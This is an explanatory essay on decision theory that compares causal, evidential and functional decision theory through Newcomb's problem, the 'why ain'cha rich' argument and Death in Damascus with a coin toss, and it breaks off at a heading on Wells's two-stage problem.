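# Judging Decision Theories by Outcomes the Agent's Disposition Does Not Cause

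## Causes, correlations and the test by outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Its main rival theories agree that she should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she evaluates an act by what she can expect it to cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she evaluates an act by how good an outcome she should expect on learning that she performs it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*, she chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best if every instance of that procedure gave it.

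The three theories give the same advice in most daily choices. When they disagree, philosophers often use the test by outcomes, which compares how well off the followers of each theory end up. This test can mislead when people who choose in a certain way fare better, but not because they choose that way.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes an agent who sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). The day before, an observer put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged her eyes to be blue and nothing if he did not. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes every month and nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 each time, and Green could not have done any better. If blue-eyed people happened to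 be the ones who one-box, people who followed the rule "take one box" would end up much richer than people who took both, but it would still be a bad rule.

Wells accepts that wealth can still be evidence of choosing well. In a second case, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. In this case the gap shows that Watson chooses better, because the result of the coin toss does not depend on who is playing.

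### Acts, dispositions and theories

An act is a single event, such as Blue taking one box on a particular day. A disposition is an agent's settled tendency to choose in a certain way. It exists before the choice and can have its own effects, for instance on someone who studies the agent and predicts what she will do. A decision theory is a rule that goes from any set of beliefs and aims to an act, so a person who adopts one acquires dispositions for situations she has never thought about.

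The essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to are irrational, because outsiders can reward an irrational agent for her disposition without making her later acts any more reasonable. For example, if a millionaire pays people for having a short temper, a short temper is worth having, but it is still foolish to shout at the waiter.

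David Gauthier took the opposite view in the 1980s. As Greene (2018) reports in *Success-First Decision Theories*, Gauthier held that a disposition is rational exactly when its holder can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as she would get under any other disposition, and that whoever rationally adopts a disposition also acts rationally in following it. He later retreated from this view. Christopher Meacham claimed more cautiously that if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, we have a prima facie reason to favor the first theory. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a repaired version of Gauthier's view on the ground that it better serves the purposes for which people ordinarily use the notion of rationality. The paper does not rely on intuitions about cases, which it says favor neither that view nor CDT.

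### The three formulas

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write all three theories in one notation. For each option open to her, the agent works out one of these quantities and then picks the option that scores highest:

$$\text{EDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid D=d,\ Obs=obs\right]$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid do(D=d),\ Obs=obs\right]$$

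$$\text{FDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})\right]$$

$U$ is utility, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its average, weighted by probability. $D$ stands for her decision and $d$ for a particular option. $Obs$ stands for what she can observe before deciding, and $obs$ for what she has observed. The upright bar means "given that". Under the EDT formula, she therefore averages utility over only the possibilities that fit what she has seen and in which she chooses $d$.

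The operator $do$ comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. Applying $do(D=d)$ sets the decision to $d$ and cuts it off from whatever normally produces it. This changes the decision's effects and leaves everything else as it was.

$\tilde{D}$ is the agent's decision rule, which fixes what she does for each thing she might observe, and $\tilde{d}$ is one such rule. The FDT formula contains no $Obs$. A follower of FDT asks which rule does best across all the situations where it might apply, without first narrowing these down to the one in front of her, a feature that MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. The $do$ in this formula also has a wider reach than the one in CDT. It changes what the procedure yields wherever the procedure runs, including in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of her. (Yudkowsky and Soares set only the output for the input at hand rather than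 the whole rule, which by their account matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents.)

An ordinary choice shows the formulas at work. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. Her utilities, with the probability of passing or failing given each option, are these:

| | Passes | Fails |
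|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 (probability 0.9) | −8 (probability 0.1) |
| Does not study | 5 (probability 0.2) | −2 (probability 0.8) |

Under EDT, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. CDT uses the probability that she would pass if something made her study. If studying is the only reason that those who study pass more often, that probability is also 0.9, compared with 0.2 if something kept her from studying, so the expected values are the same. FDT gives the same values too, because her decision rule affects the exam only through her studying. Nobody is predicting her, and nobody else runs her decision procedure. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three theories agree whenever everything that correlates with the act, apart from the decision procedure that produces it, does so because the act causes it.

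Now suppose that talent alone determines who passes, and that talented students also enjoy studying. The frequencies can stay at 0.9 and 0.2. If the student has no better evidence of her talent than whether she studies, the EDT calculation does not change and she should still study. Under CDT she should not study, because studying leaves her 4 units worse off if she is going to pass and 6 units worse off if she is going to fail, and has no effect on whether she passes. Under FDT she should not study either, since a talent for the subject is neither a copy nor a forecast of her reasoning.

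According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, most defenders of CDT are moved by the idea that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. The textbook chapter also gives two reasons people may favor EDT. EDT needs no notion of cause, which Bertrand Russell wanted to drop from philosophy, and it never advises an agent to pick an act she finds less desirable than an available alternative.

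### How an outcome can be tied to a choice

MacDermott and colleagues use graphs in which the decision rule has its own node, separate from the act. This node represents the agent's disposition. In the simplified versions below, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first from outside would change the second.

The plainest tie is the one between studying and passing in the original example. The act causes the outcome, and all three theories take account of it:

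```
decision rule ---> act ---> outcome
```

A disposition can also reach the outcome by a second route, past the act:

```
decision rule ---> act ---------> outcome
      |                              ^
      +----------> prediction -------+
```

In some decision problems, somebody learns how the agent is disposed to choose and gives or withholds a benefit accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts a million in a box only if she expects the agent to one-box. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the agent's rule for choosing to both the act and the prediction. CDT sets the act from outside, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act has no bearing on the prediction. EDT treats the act as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. FDT sets the rule itself, so it counts the rule's effects through both the act and the prediction.

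In other cases an earlier fact lies behind the disposition and affects the outcome separately:

```
common cause ---> decision rule ---> act ---> outcome
      |                                          ^
      +------------------------------------------+
```

The student's talent in the altered example is a common cause of this kind, and so is the lesion that produces both a love of smoking and cancer in a well-known puzzle. Setting the act or the rule does not change the common cause, so CDT and FDT both ignore the correlation. EDT counts it only if the act would give the agent new evidence about the cause. Blue already knows the color of Blue's own eyes, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, as Wells points out.

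A correlation can come, too, from two agents' using the same procedure:

```
shared procedure ---> own act -----------> outcome
        |                                     ^
        +-----------> other agent's act ------+
```

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one calculator show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can infer what the other will show for the same sum, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, meaning that both results depend on the same mathematical function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors do not depend on each other in this way, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

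MacDermott and colleagues show that this diagram has two readings. On the physical reading, which CDT uses, the shared source code is just another common cause, and changing one agent's rule does not change the other's. On the logical reading, which FDT uses, changing the rule means changing the code's output everywhere, so the other agent's act changes too. The drawback of the logical reading, acknowledged in both papers, is that nobody has yet worked out how to discover logical dependence from observation and experiment, as one can with causes.

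Finally, a correlation may exist only inside the group that somebody has picked out:

```
act ---> inclusion in the group <--- outcome
```

Suppose 100 people play a game of pure chance. Half of them shout while playing, and half of them win. Shouting makes no difference, so there are 25 players in each of the four combinations. A newspaper then reports on everyone who shouted or won. All 25 quiet players in the report won, but only 25 of the 50 shouters did. A reader who knows only the report will think that keeping quiet helps people win, although among all 100 players it does not. A letter sent to some people and not to others can create the same kind of misleading correlation.

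### What the test must fix

In the general form of the test, the tester describes a decision problem in which agents differ in one respect, works out from the description what each kind of agent receives on average over many repetitions, and favors the kind that receives more. A single problem proves little because, as Weatherson (2024) observes in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, for almost any two theories there are possible cases where one does better on average than the other. Even a single problem gives no definite result until the tester has settled what varies, what stays constant, and which agents the average includes.

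Greene likens the test to a drug trial carried out in thought. The trial can vary either the act or the theory. If it varies the act, it begins at the moment of choice, and whatever the agent's character has already brought about stays fixed. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could run such a trial in practice, by finding similar agents who face the same problem and assigning them acts at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. If the trial varies the theory, it begins when an agent could first adopt a theory, and the result counts everything that her adopting it causes from then on, including what other people come to expect of her. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a trial of roughly this kind, which assigns decision rules at random instead of acts.

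Some of what the test must hold constant is uncontroversial. Greene wants the agents to have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, since a flu treatment is no worse for failing people who wrongly think they have the flu. He also excludes rewards that refer to the theory itself. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, imagines a dinner at which known followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is no evidence about which group reasons better. There is no such agreement about what else to hold constant. When acts are being tested, a follower of CDT holds constant everything that the act does not cause. A follower of EDT holds constant only what the act gives no evidence about, and lets the rest vary with the act. Each therefore designs a test that already assumes much of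 the theory in dispute.

The same split reappears in the choice of a comparison group. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, expresses it with one formula:

$$CER(A \mid B) = \sum_K \Pr(K \mid B)\cdot V(AK)$$

Each $K$ is a possible state of the world outside the agent's control, $\Pr(K \mid B)$ is its probability given that she chooses $B$, and $V(AK)$ is the value to her of choosing $A$ when $K$ holds. The sum is the average return of $A$ in the long run that someone who chooses $B$ should expect to face. For the students whose talent settles the exam, studying does better if each group stays in its own long run, since those who study average 0.1 and those who do not average −0.6. On the same facts, not studying does better if both options face the same long run. In the long run of those who study, where 90 percent are going to pass anyway, not studying would average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2)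 = 4.3, compared with 0.1 for studying. In the long run of those who do not study, studying would average −6.2, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

The fair comparison depends on when two people count as facing the same choice, and Schwarz distinguishes several answers. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, requires that they have the same information. Schwarz requires that all the relevant facts beyond their control be the same. Defenders of FDT count people as facing the same choice when one general description of the problem fits them all, even if they see different things. Schwarz concedes that he can't argue for his own answer without assuming his side of the dispute. He finds no independent argument for the other answers either, and concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question. *Richness and rationality* also holds that the argument from wealth does not settle whether CDT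 is adequate.

Wells is less pessimistic. He trusts a comparison as long as the agents had an equal opportunity to do well, as Watson and Dudley did but Blue and Green did not. But much depends on how one classifies the effects of the agent's own disposition. Wells counts the effects it has already had as part of her circumstances, like the color of her eyes, because she can no longer change them when she chooses. When Greene tests a theory, he counts the effects of adopting it as part of its performance.

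## Newcomb's problem and the argument from wealth

Most of the dispute over the test by outcomes grew out of a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of the puzzle from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", where he admitted that he was not satisfied with his own attempts to solve it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, report that he returned to it in 1974 and 1993.

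In Nozick's version, a being has often predicted an agent's choices and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong. She now faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the second. The being put the million in the second box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both or let a coin toss decide.

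Gallow moves the problem to a game show, where two contestants, Erica and Chloe, argue about it afterwards over coffee. The transparent box holds $10,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Before filming, a program studies each contestant's brain scans, psychological tests and social media accounts and predicts what she will do. It turns out to be right about 90 percent of those who take one box and about 90 percent of those who take both. Contestants learn the rules only once filming has begun, so none of them can have prepared for the scan. These are the possible winnings:

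| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

The contestant's act cannot change what is in the opaque box, because the producers filled it or left it empty before filming. Her brain and habits at that time led to the prediction and also shape her choice. If the program expected a contestant to take one box and she grabbed both by accident, the million would still be there, and she would go home with $1,010,000.

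The two principles in Nozick's title conflict here. Under the dominance principle, an agent should take an option that does better than the other in every state. Taking both boxes yields $10,000 more whether or not the million is there. Following the principle leads to bad choices when the act influences the state, as in the original exam example, where studying influences whether the student passes. A contestant's choice does not influence what is in the boxes, so the dominance argument holds under CDT, which recommends taking both.

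EDT calculates the expected utility of taking one box as 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000, and of taking both as 0.1 × $1,010,000 + 0.9 × $10,000 = $110,000. (In the published version of his paper, Gallow puts only $1,000 in the transparent box, which lowers the second figure to $101,000.) With $10,000 in the transparent box, the program only has to be right more than 50.5 percent of the time for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

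FDT also recommends one-boxing, provided that the program works by modeling how the contestant decides.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box usually leave with a million, and some of them ask the two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson sets out their version of it in four steps:

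1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows that one-boxing will do better on average, it is rational to take one box.

The first step compares average winnings, because a single result can be luck. In Gallow's dialogue, a contestant named Chris takes both boxes, finds the million and ends up richer than Erica. Erica asks him to imagine that they each repeat their choice many times. The more often they play, the more likely it is that her average will be close to the $900,000 worked out above, and his to the $110,000. She adds that if a choice is rational once, it is rational every time, so nobody should make a choice that would leave them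 poorer in the long run.

The second step separates the argument from hindsight. A lottery winner gets rich, but she could not have foreseen it, so her win does not show that buying the ticket was rational. Two-boxers, however, can expect to end up with less than one-boxers. David Lewis, who defended two-boxing, grants this in his 1981 paper *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"*, writing that two-boxers "knew what to expect".

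Two-boxers can therefore accept all four steps, as long as "foreseeably worse" means only that people who choose the option foreseeably end up with less. They reject the conclusion, which needs the further premise that an option is irrational if those who choose it foreseeably end up with less. Wells objects that this premise is question-begging. EDT is the rule of choosing the option with the highest average return, given that one takes it, so nobody who accepts CDT has a reason to grant the premise.

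Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, and this difference needs an explanation. According to the evidentialist (a defender of EDT), the best explanation is that one-boxers choose rationally and two-boxers do not. This version of the argument does not assume EDT's definition of a good choice, but it fails if there is a better explanation of the difference in wealth.

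### The equal-opportunity reply

Two-boxers say that one-boxers end up richer because they had more money in front of them. *Poor one-boxers* gives an example in which one-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, while two-boxers mostly choose between $0 and $10. A one-boxer who leaves with $100 could have had $10 more, while a two-boxer who leaves with $10 has taken the larger sum available to her.

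Lewis says that when the two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had". He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, who concluded that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding the irrationality he foresees. Lewis prefers to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", because the reward comes before the irrational act and the act does not cause it.

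Wells bases the reply on a distinction between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. Suppose the predictor looks for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property then regularly get a chance to win a million that people without it usually don't get. This difference in opportunity explains the whole gap in wealth without assuming that anyone chose well. The explanation has the same form as the one for why blue-eyed Blue gets richer than green-eyed Green.

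Blue already knows Blue's eye color, but a contestant in Newcomb's problem does not know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is strong evidence about it. An evidentialist can therefore agree with Wells about eye color and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. The eye-color case refutes arguments that rely on wealth alone, but it does not show that evidence about one's opportunities is irrelevant when one's choice supplies that evidence.

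Many people feel that a contestant can choose whether to be among the rich or the poor. Schwarz compares this to arguing that one should buy a first-class ticket because everyone who flies first class is rich and most people in economy are not. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica says that she makes her own opportunities by taking one box. Chloe replies that if earlier choices have no effect on later predictions, the program could make its predictions for every round before the first one. How often Erica will find a million in front of her is already settled when she first chooses. Erica concedes that she does not literally make her opportunities, but she still wants the evidence that she has good ones.

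Another objection to the reply comes from the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, somebody stands ready to force a person to act in a certain way if she shows any sign of doing otherwise, but never has to step in because she acts that way on her own. Advocates of such cases typically say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who agrees cannot also excuse the two-boxers by saying that they never had an opportunity to get more. Two-boxers who think that the person in a Frankfurt case did have an opportunity to do otherwise can still give the reply.

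### Which long run to compare

Gallow turns the quarrel into a disagreement about two rules, both of which use CER(A | B), the average return of A in the long run of those who choose B. For Newcomb's problem, it takes four values:

| | Long run of those who take one box (million there 90% of the time) | Long run of those who take both (million there 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
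| Taking both boxes | $910,000 | $110,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree on every number in this table and disagree about which ones to compare. Writing ∼A for the alternative to A, their rules are:

$$\text{Erica: choosing } A \text{ is irrational if and only if } CER(A \mid A) < CER(\sim\! A \mid \sim\! A)$$

$$\text{Chloe: choosing } A \text{ is irrational if and only if } CER(A \mid A) < CER(\sim\! A \mid A)$$

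Erica judges each option by the long-run average of the people who choose it. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000, so she concludes that two-boxing is irrational. Chloe instead compares both options within the same group's long run. One-boxers would average $910,000 if they took both boxes, so she concludes that one-boxing is irrational. Two-boxing is not irrational by her test, because two-boxers would average only $100,000 if they took one box.

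CER(A | A) is the EDT value of A, so Erica's rule amounts to following EDT. Chloe's rule holds the contents of the boxes fixed while the act varies, as CDT does, so it gives CDT's verdict. The formulas make the disagreement precise, but they give neither Erica nor Chloe a reason to change her view.

Chloe first tries to avoid conditioning on either choice. She proposes a single long run for everybody, in which the million is there as often as the probability she gives it before choosing. Erica points out that this probability depends on how likely Chloe thinks she is to take both boxes. If she gives that a probability of t, the probability of the million is 90% − 80% × t, which falls from 90 percent to 10 percent as t rises from 0 to 1. This doesn't weaken Chloe's case in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes brings $10,000 more whatever the probability of the million is. The dependence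 on t matters in games where the better option depends on how likely she is to take it.

### The game with two doors

In one of these games, contestants open either a black door or a white door. The program predicts which door each contestant will open, and it is right 80 percent of the time. There is $100 behind the door it predicted the contestant would not open, and nothing behind the other.

A contestant who chooses black should expect to find the money 20 percent of the time and average $20. Choosing white in those same games would average $80. Chloe's rule therefore rules out black and, because the doors are symmetrical, it also rules out white. Yet she has to open one of them. She could say that the game has no rational choice, as Harper once suggested, but she does not want to. Erica's rule permits either door, because contestants average $20 whichever one they choose.

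Chloe looks for a long run that favors neither door. When she leans toward the black door, the white one looks better to her, and vice versa. The doors look equally good only when she is equally likely to choose either. She therefore proposes to judge methods of choosing instead of single acts, and to judge them by how they do in the long run for someone who picks each door half the time. The money is then behind each door half the time, so every method seems to average $50. But that average assumes the program cannot predict her individual choices. It can, even when she mixes them, so she actually averages $20.

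Chloe then tries treating every player as unpredictable, and Erica answers with a game involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the program predicted Y and nothing if it predicted X, and the program is right 90 percent of the time. The two envelopes look equally good to Chloe when she is 87.5 percent likely to take X. If the program could not predict her individual choices, choosing at these odds would average $20, as much as taking Y every time. Against the real program it averages only $11.25. Chloe cannot explain why she should be guided by her return in a long run she knows she will never face instead of her return in the actual one.

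### Wealth created and wealth held

In the end, Chloe accepts that each player has to be judged in her own long run. She still refuses to count everything that the player takes home, because part of it is money that the program provided. She asks how much more the player could have made on average by switching to the other option while the predictions stayed as they were:

$$CL(A) = CER(\sim\! A \mid A) - CER(A \mid A)$$

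Gallow calls this the Chloe loss of A. A positive figure is money that the player squanders by her choice, and a negative one is money that she earns by it. An option is irrational if its loss is greater than that of the alternative. In the three games, the losses are:

| Game | Option | Average winnings | Average if she switched | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | One box | $900,000 | $910,000 | $10,000 |
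| Boxes | Both boxes | $110,000 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
| Doors | Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelopes | Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

The rule still recommends taking both boxes, and it no longer rules out both doors. A player cannot avoid squandering $60, whichever door she opens, while a one-boxer squanders $10,000 that she could have kept. Chloe concludes that the wealth people create by their choices, not the wealth they hold, shows whether they choose rationally.

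In the envelope case, the rule recommends X, although people who take X average $10 and people who take Y average $20. Chloe accepts that rational people can predictably do worse. Her measure does connect rational choice with money, so she no longer has to say that outcomes are irrelevant. But it counts only the difference that a player's act causes, and an evidentialist has no reason to measure success that way. Not every defender of CDT would agree with her either. According to Weatherson, all causal theories recommend an option that does better whatever the prediction was, as taking both boxes does, but they give at least four different verdicts, one of which agrees with EDT, when the better option depends on the prediction.

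### Whether the debate is at an impasse

Lewis called the debate a standoff. He would have liked both sides to accept that a predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who instead leaves a million exactly when he expects the subject to make the choice that EDT condemns.

No predictor can leave a million exactly when it foresees that the agent will do what EDT condemns, because every case leads to a contradiction. If EDT condemned taking one box, one-boxers would find the million and two-boxers would not, so EDT would recommend taking one box. If it condemned taking both, two-boxers would find the million and get the thousand as well, so EDT would recommend taking both. If it condemned neither, the predictor would never leave a million and taking both boxes would be better by a thousand, so EDT would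 condemn taking one. At the moment of choice, a follower of EDT can never expect to do better by an act that EDT condemns. She can therefore deny, without inconsistency, Lewis's equally consistent claim that rational people may foreseeably end up poorer.

The philosopher Adam Bales reaches the same result from a condition he thinks both sides can accept. The condition is that we can compare two groups to learn who chose rationally only if their circumstances are alike in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. The comparison of one-boxers with two-boxers meets this condition if "making a difference" means giving evidence, but not if it means causing. The argument from wealth therefore refutes CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, and with it CDT. Bales finds the same fault in a quick argument for CDT, which starts from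 the premise that a rational agent cares about the difference she makes and assumes that this difference is causal.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to resolve the dispute with another game. Houdini, a perfect predictor, fills three crates according to his prediction and lets the agent take one. People who choose crate A leave with $1,000,000, and people who choose crate C leave with nothing. Yet a follower of CDT who knows herself well seems bound to choose C. Crate B never pays less than A, and pays more if Houdini predicted A, so she rules out A. Once she is sure that Houdini did not predict A, C beats B in the same way.

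Hare and Hedden point out that C is no better than the other crates even by the causal standard, since someone who chooses C faces three empty crates. The evidential comparison counts against C, so neither comparison favors it. Bales replies that this is not enough to refute CDT. C is also no worse than the other crates by the causal standard, so one must still reject that standard before the poverty of those who choose C shows that they chose badly. He seems right, but those who choose C lack a consolation that two-boxers have in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing earns an extra $10,000 by the causal standard.

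Arif Ahmed does not accept that the two sides are on an equal footing. In a passage Schwarz quotes, he complains that defenders of CDT "just intuit" that it matters how things would be if one acted otherwise, and hold to this despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such questions do better. Schwarz makes the same complaint about evidentialists, saying that they just intuit that it matters how things will be if one does act in a certain way, and give up a guaranteed sum because of this intuition.

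Schwarz also asks whether Ahmed would accept the evidence of averages when it goes against EDT, as it does in a betting game that Frank Arntzenius described. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they lose. A bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they lose. Before betting, the agent hears from a perfect predictor whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, she expects to gain $2 by betting on the Red Sox and $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox in both cases, and its followers lose an average of 70 cents a game, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

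Ahmed answers that a result counts as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the information she has when she chooses. Once she knows that her bet will win, she can foresee doing better with the Red Sox. Ahmed and Price likewise object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts, and they argue that his example is subtly incoherent. But averaging only over people with the agent's information, and weighting the outcomes by their probabilities given each act, gives the quantity EDT already tells her to maximize. As Schwarz says, the argument for EDT then has EDT as a premise. Without the restriction to people with her information, the argument would count against EDT in the betting game.

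Weatherson raises a further difficulty for evidentialists who want to compare only people with the same beliefs. Wells argues that EDT does worse in a two-stage case, and Ahmed objects that the agents in it hold different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that this standard would make the comparison in Newcomb's problem unfair too. A follower of CDT expects to take both boxes and so believes that the opaque one is empty, while a follower of EDT believes that hers holds a million.

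Despite the impasse, Schwarz, who would take both boxes, says everyone agrees that a person who could commit to a choice before the prediction is made should commit to taking one box. That commitment would cause the million to be there.

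## Death in Damascus and two-stage choices

Followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, but poorer in some others. In at least one other problem, followers of CDT do worse than followers of EDT even though no less money was available to them.

### A coin toss that Death cannot predict

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, retell an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, because that is where their appointment had always been. In *Death in Damascus*, the decision problem based on this story, Death works from an appointment book that he fills in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be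 in.

A man who knows this and leans toward Aleppo has strong evidence that Death will be there, so CDT favors Damascus. As soon as he leans toward Damascus, CDT favors Aleppo. EDT rates both cities as equally bad, and the Alignment Forum's page *death in damascus* adds that EDT's followers will choose the more comfortable place to spend their last day. Death finds nearly all followers of both theories, so outcomes do not distinguish the theories here.

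"Dicing with Death" (Ahmed 2014) adds to Death in Damascus a merchant who sells the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee. The man can let the coin decide where he goes. Death may have foreseen that the man would buy the toss, but he cannot foresee how the coin will land. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d. If Death is always right about people who choose a city themselves, none of them survive, while half of those who toss the coin do. EDT therefore values each city at 0 and the coin at 5 − d, so it recommends the coin. FDT also recommends the coin if Death predicts by modeling how the man decides.

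CDT uses the probability p that the man gives, before choosing, to Death's being in Damascus:

$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 10p, \qquad U(\text{Damascus}) = 10(1-p), \qquad U(\text{coin}) = 5 - d$$

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The coin is worth less than 5, so CDT never recommends it, however small the fee.

This result is harder to excuse than the poverty of two-boxers. A two-boxer can say that there was no million for her to take, but every man who meets Death has one safe city within reach, whether or not he buys the coin toss. A man who dies in Aleppo would have lived if he had gone to Damascus, while a man who tosses the coin could on average have saved only the fee by choosing a city directly. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe settles on judging a choice by how much the person would have gained by switching, and the coin is the better choice by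 that measure too.

### Whether CDT really refuses the coin

Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, replies that the calculation leaves out what happens while the man deliberates. If he becomes more inclined to stay in Damascus, he has to raise his probability that Death is there, and Aleppo starts to look better. He comes to rest only when he is equally inclined toward both cities and certain not to toss the coin. Something other than reasoning then has to break the tie, and to him it will look like chance. How well he does depends on what Death can predict. Schwarz gives these average scores:

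| What Death can predict | Followers of CDT | Followers of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument requires that Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin toss. Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided in that case. A man who knows that Death has foreseen the tie-break expects to die if he remains undecided, so every definite option looks better to him. But no definite option is stable either. If he is sure that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival and saves the fee. CDT therefore seems to permit nothing. Schwarz finds this a little awkward, and suggests that decision theory may have no advice here, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. By the measure he proposes, the best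 unstable state is deciding to toss the coin.

Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition that tossing is obviously right by supposing that the man loses his arms if he tosses. If he is confident that he will toss, he should think that he could go to Aleppo, have a fair chance of living and keep his arms. This makes tossing look less attractive, but men who reason this way and go to Aleppo still find Death there.

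Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, doubts that Death could have the powers Ahmed gives him. Death can't extrapolate from the man's past, because the man has never been in such a situation before, and simulating the man's reasoning would end in the same tie. But what looks like chance to the man may have causes in his brain that an observer could detect. The argument also works with a much weaker predictor. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem* (edited by Arif Ahmed), describes an evil genius who is right 60 percent of the time and has put poison in whichever of two vials she expects the agent to drink. People who choose a vial themselves survive 40 percent of the time, while those who pay a small sum to let a coin decide survive 50 percent of the time, yet CDT still forbids paying.

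Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar on his hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker until he kicks, and everyone agrees that the kicker should use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is useless here, and that people want Ahmed's coin only because they imagine Death still watching. But if the goalkeeper is still as good as before, kickers who choose a side score 1 percent of the time, while those who use the gadget score half the time. Lu concedes that followers of CDT fare badly against Death, but blames the situation, since one could equally imagine a demon who punishes people for deliberating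 causally. However, Ahmed's Death kills anyone whose destination he can foresee, whatever decision theory the person follows.

James Joyce, who defends CDT, thinks that people confuse two problems. In one, the agent chooses among the left vial, the right vial and the coin. In the other, she first decides whether to use the coin, and chooses a vial only if she declines it. CDT recommends the coin in the two-stage problem, because declining it would cause her to make a later choice that is 60 percent likely to kill her. In the one-stage problem, Joyce says, she should deliberate until the two vials look equally good and then just pick one. Gallow objects that this pick also comes after rational deliberation has ended and is just as likely to kill her. He sees no reason to consider that danger only in the two-stage problem.

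### Wells's two-stage problem

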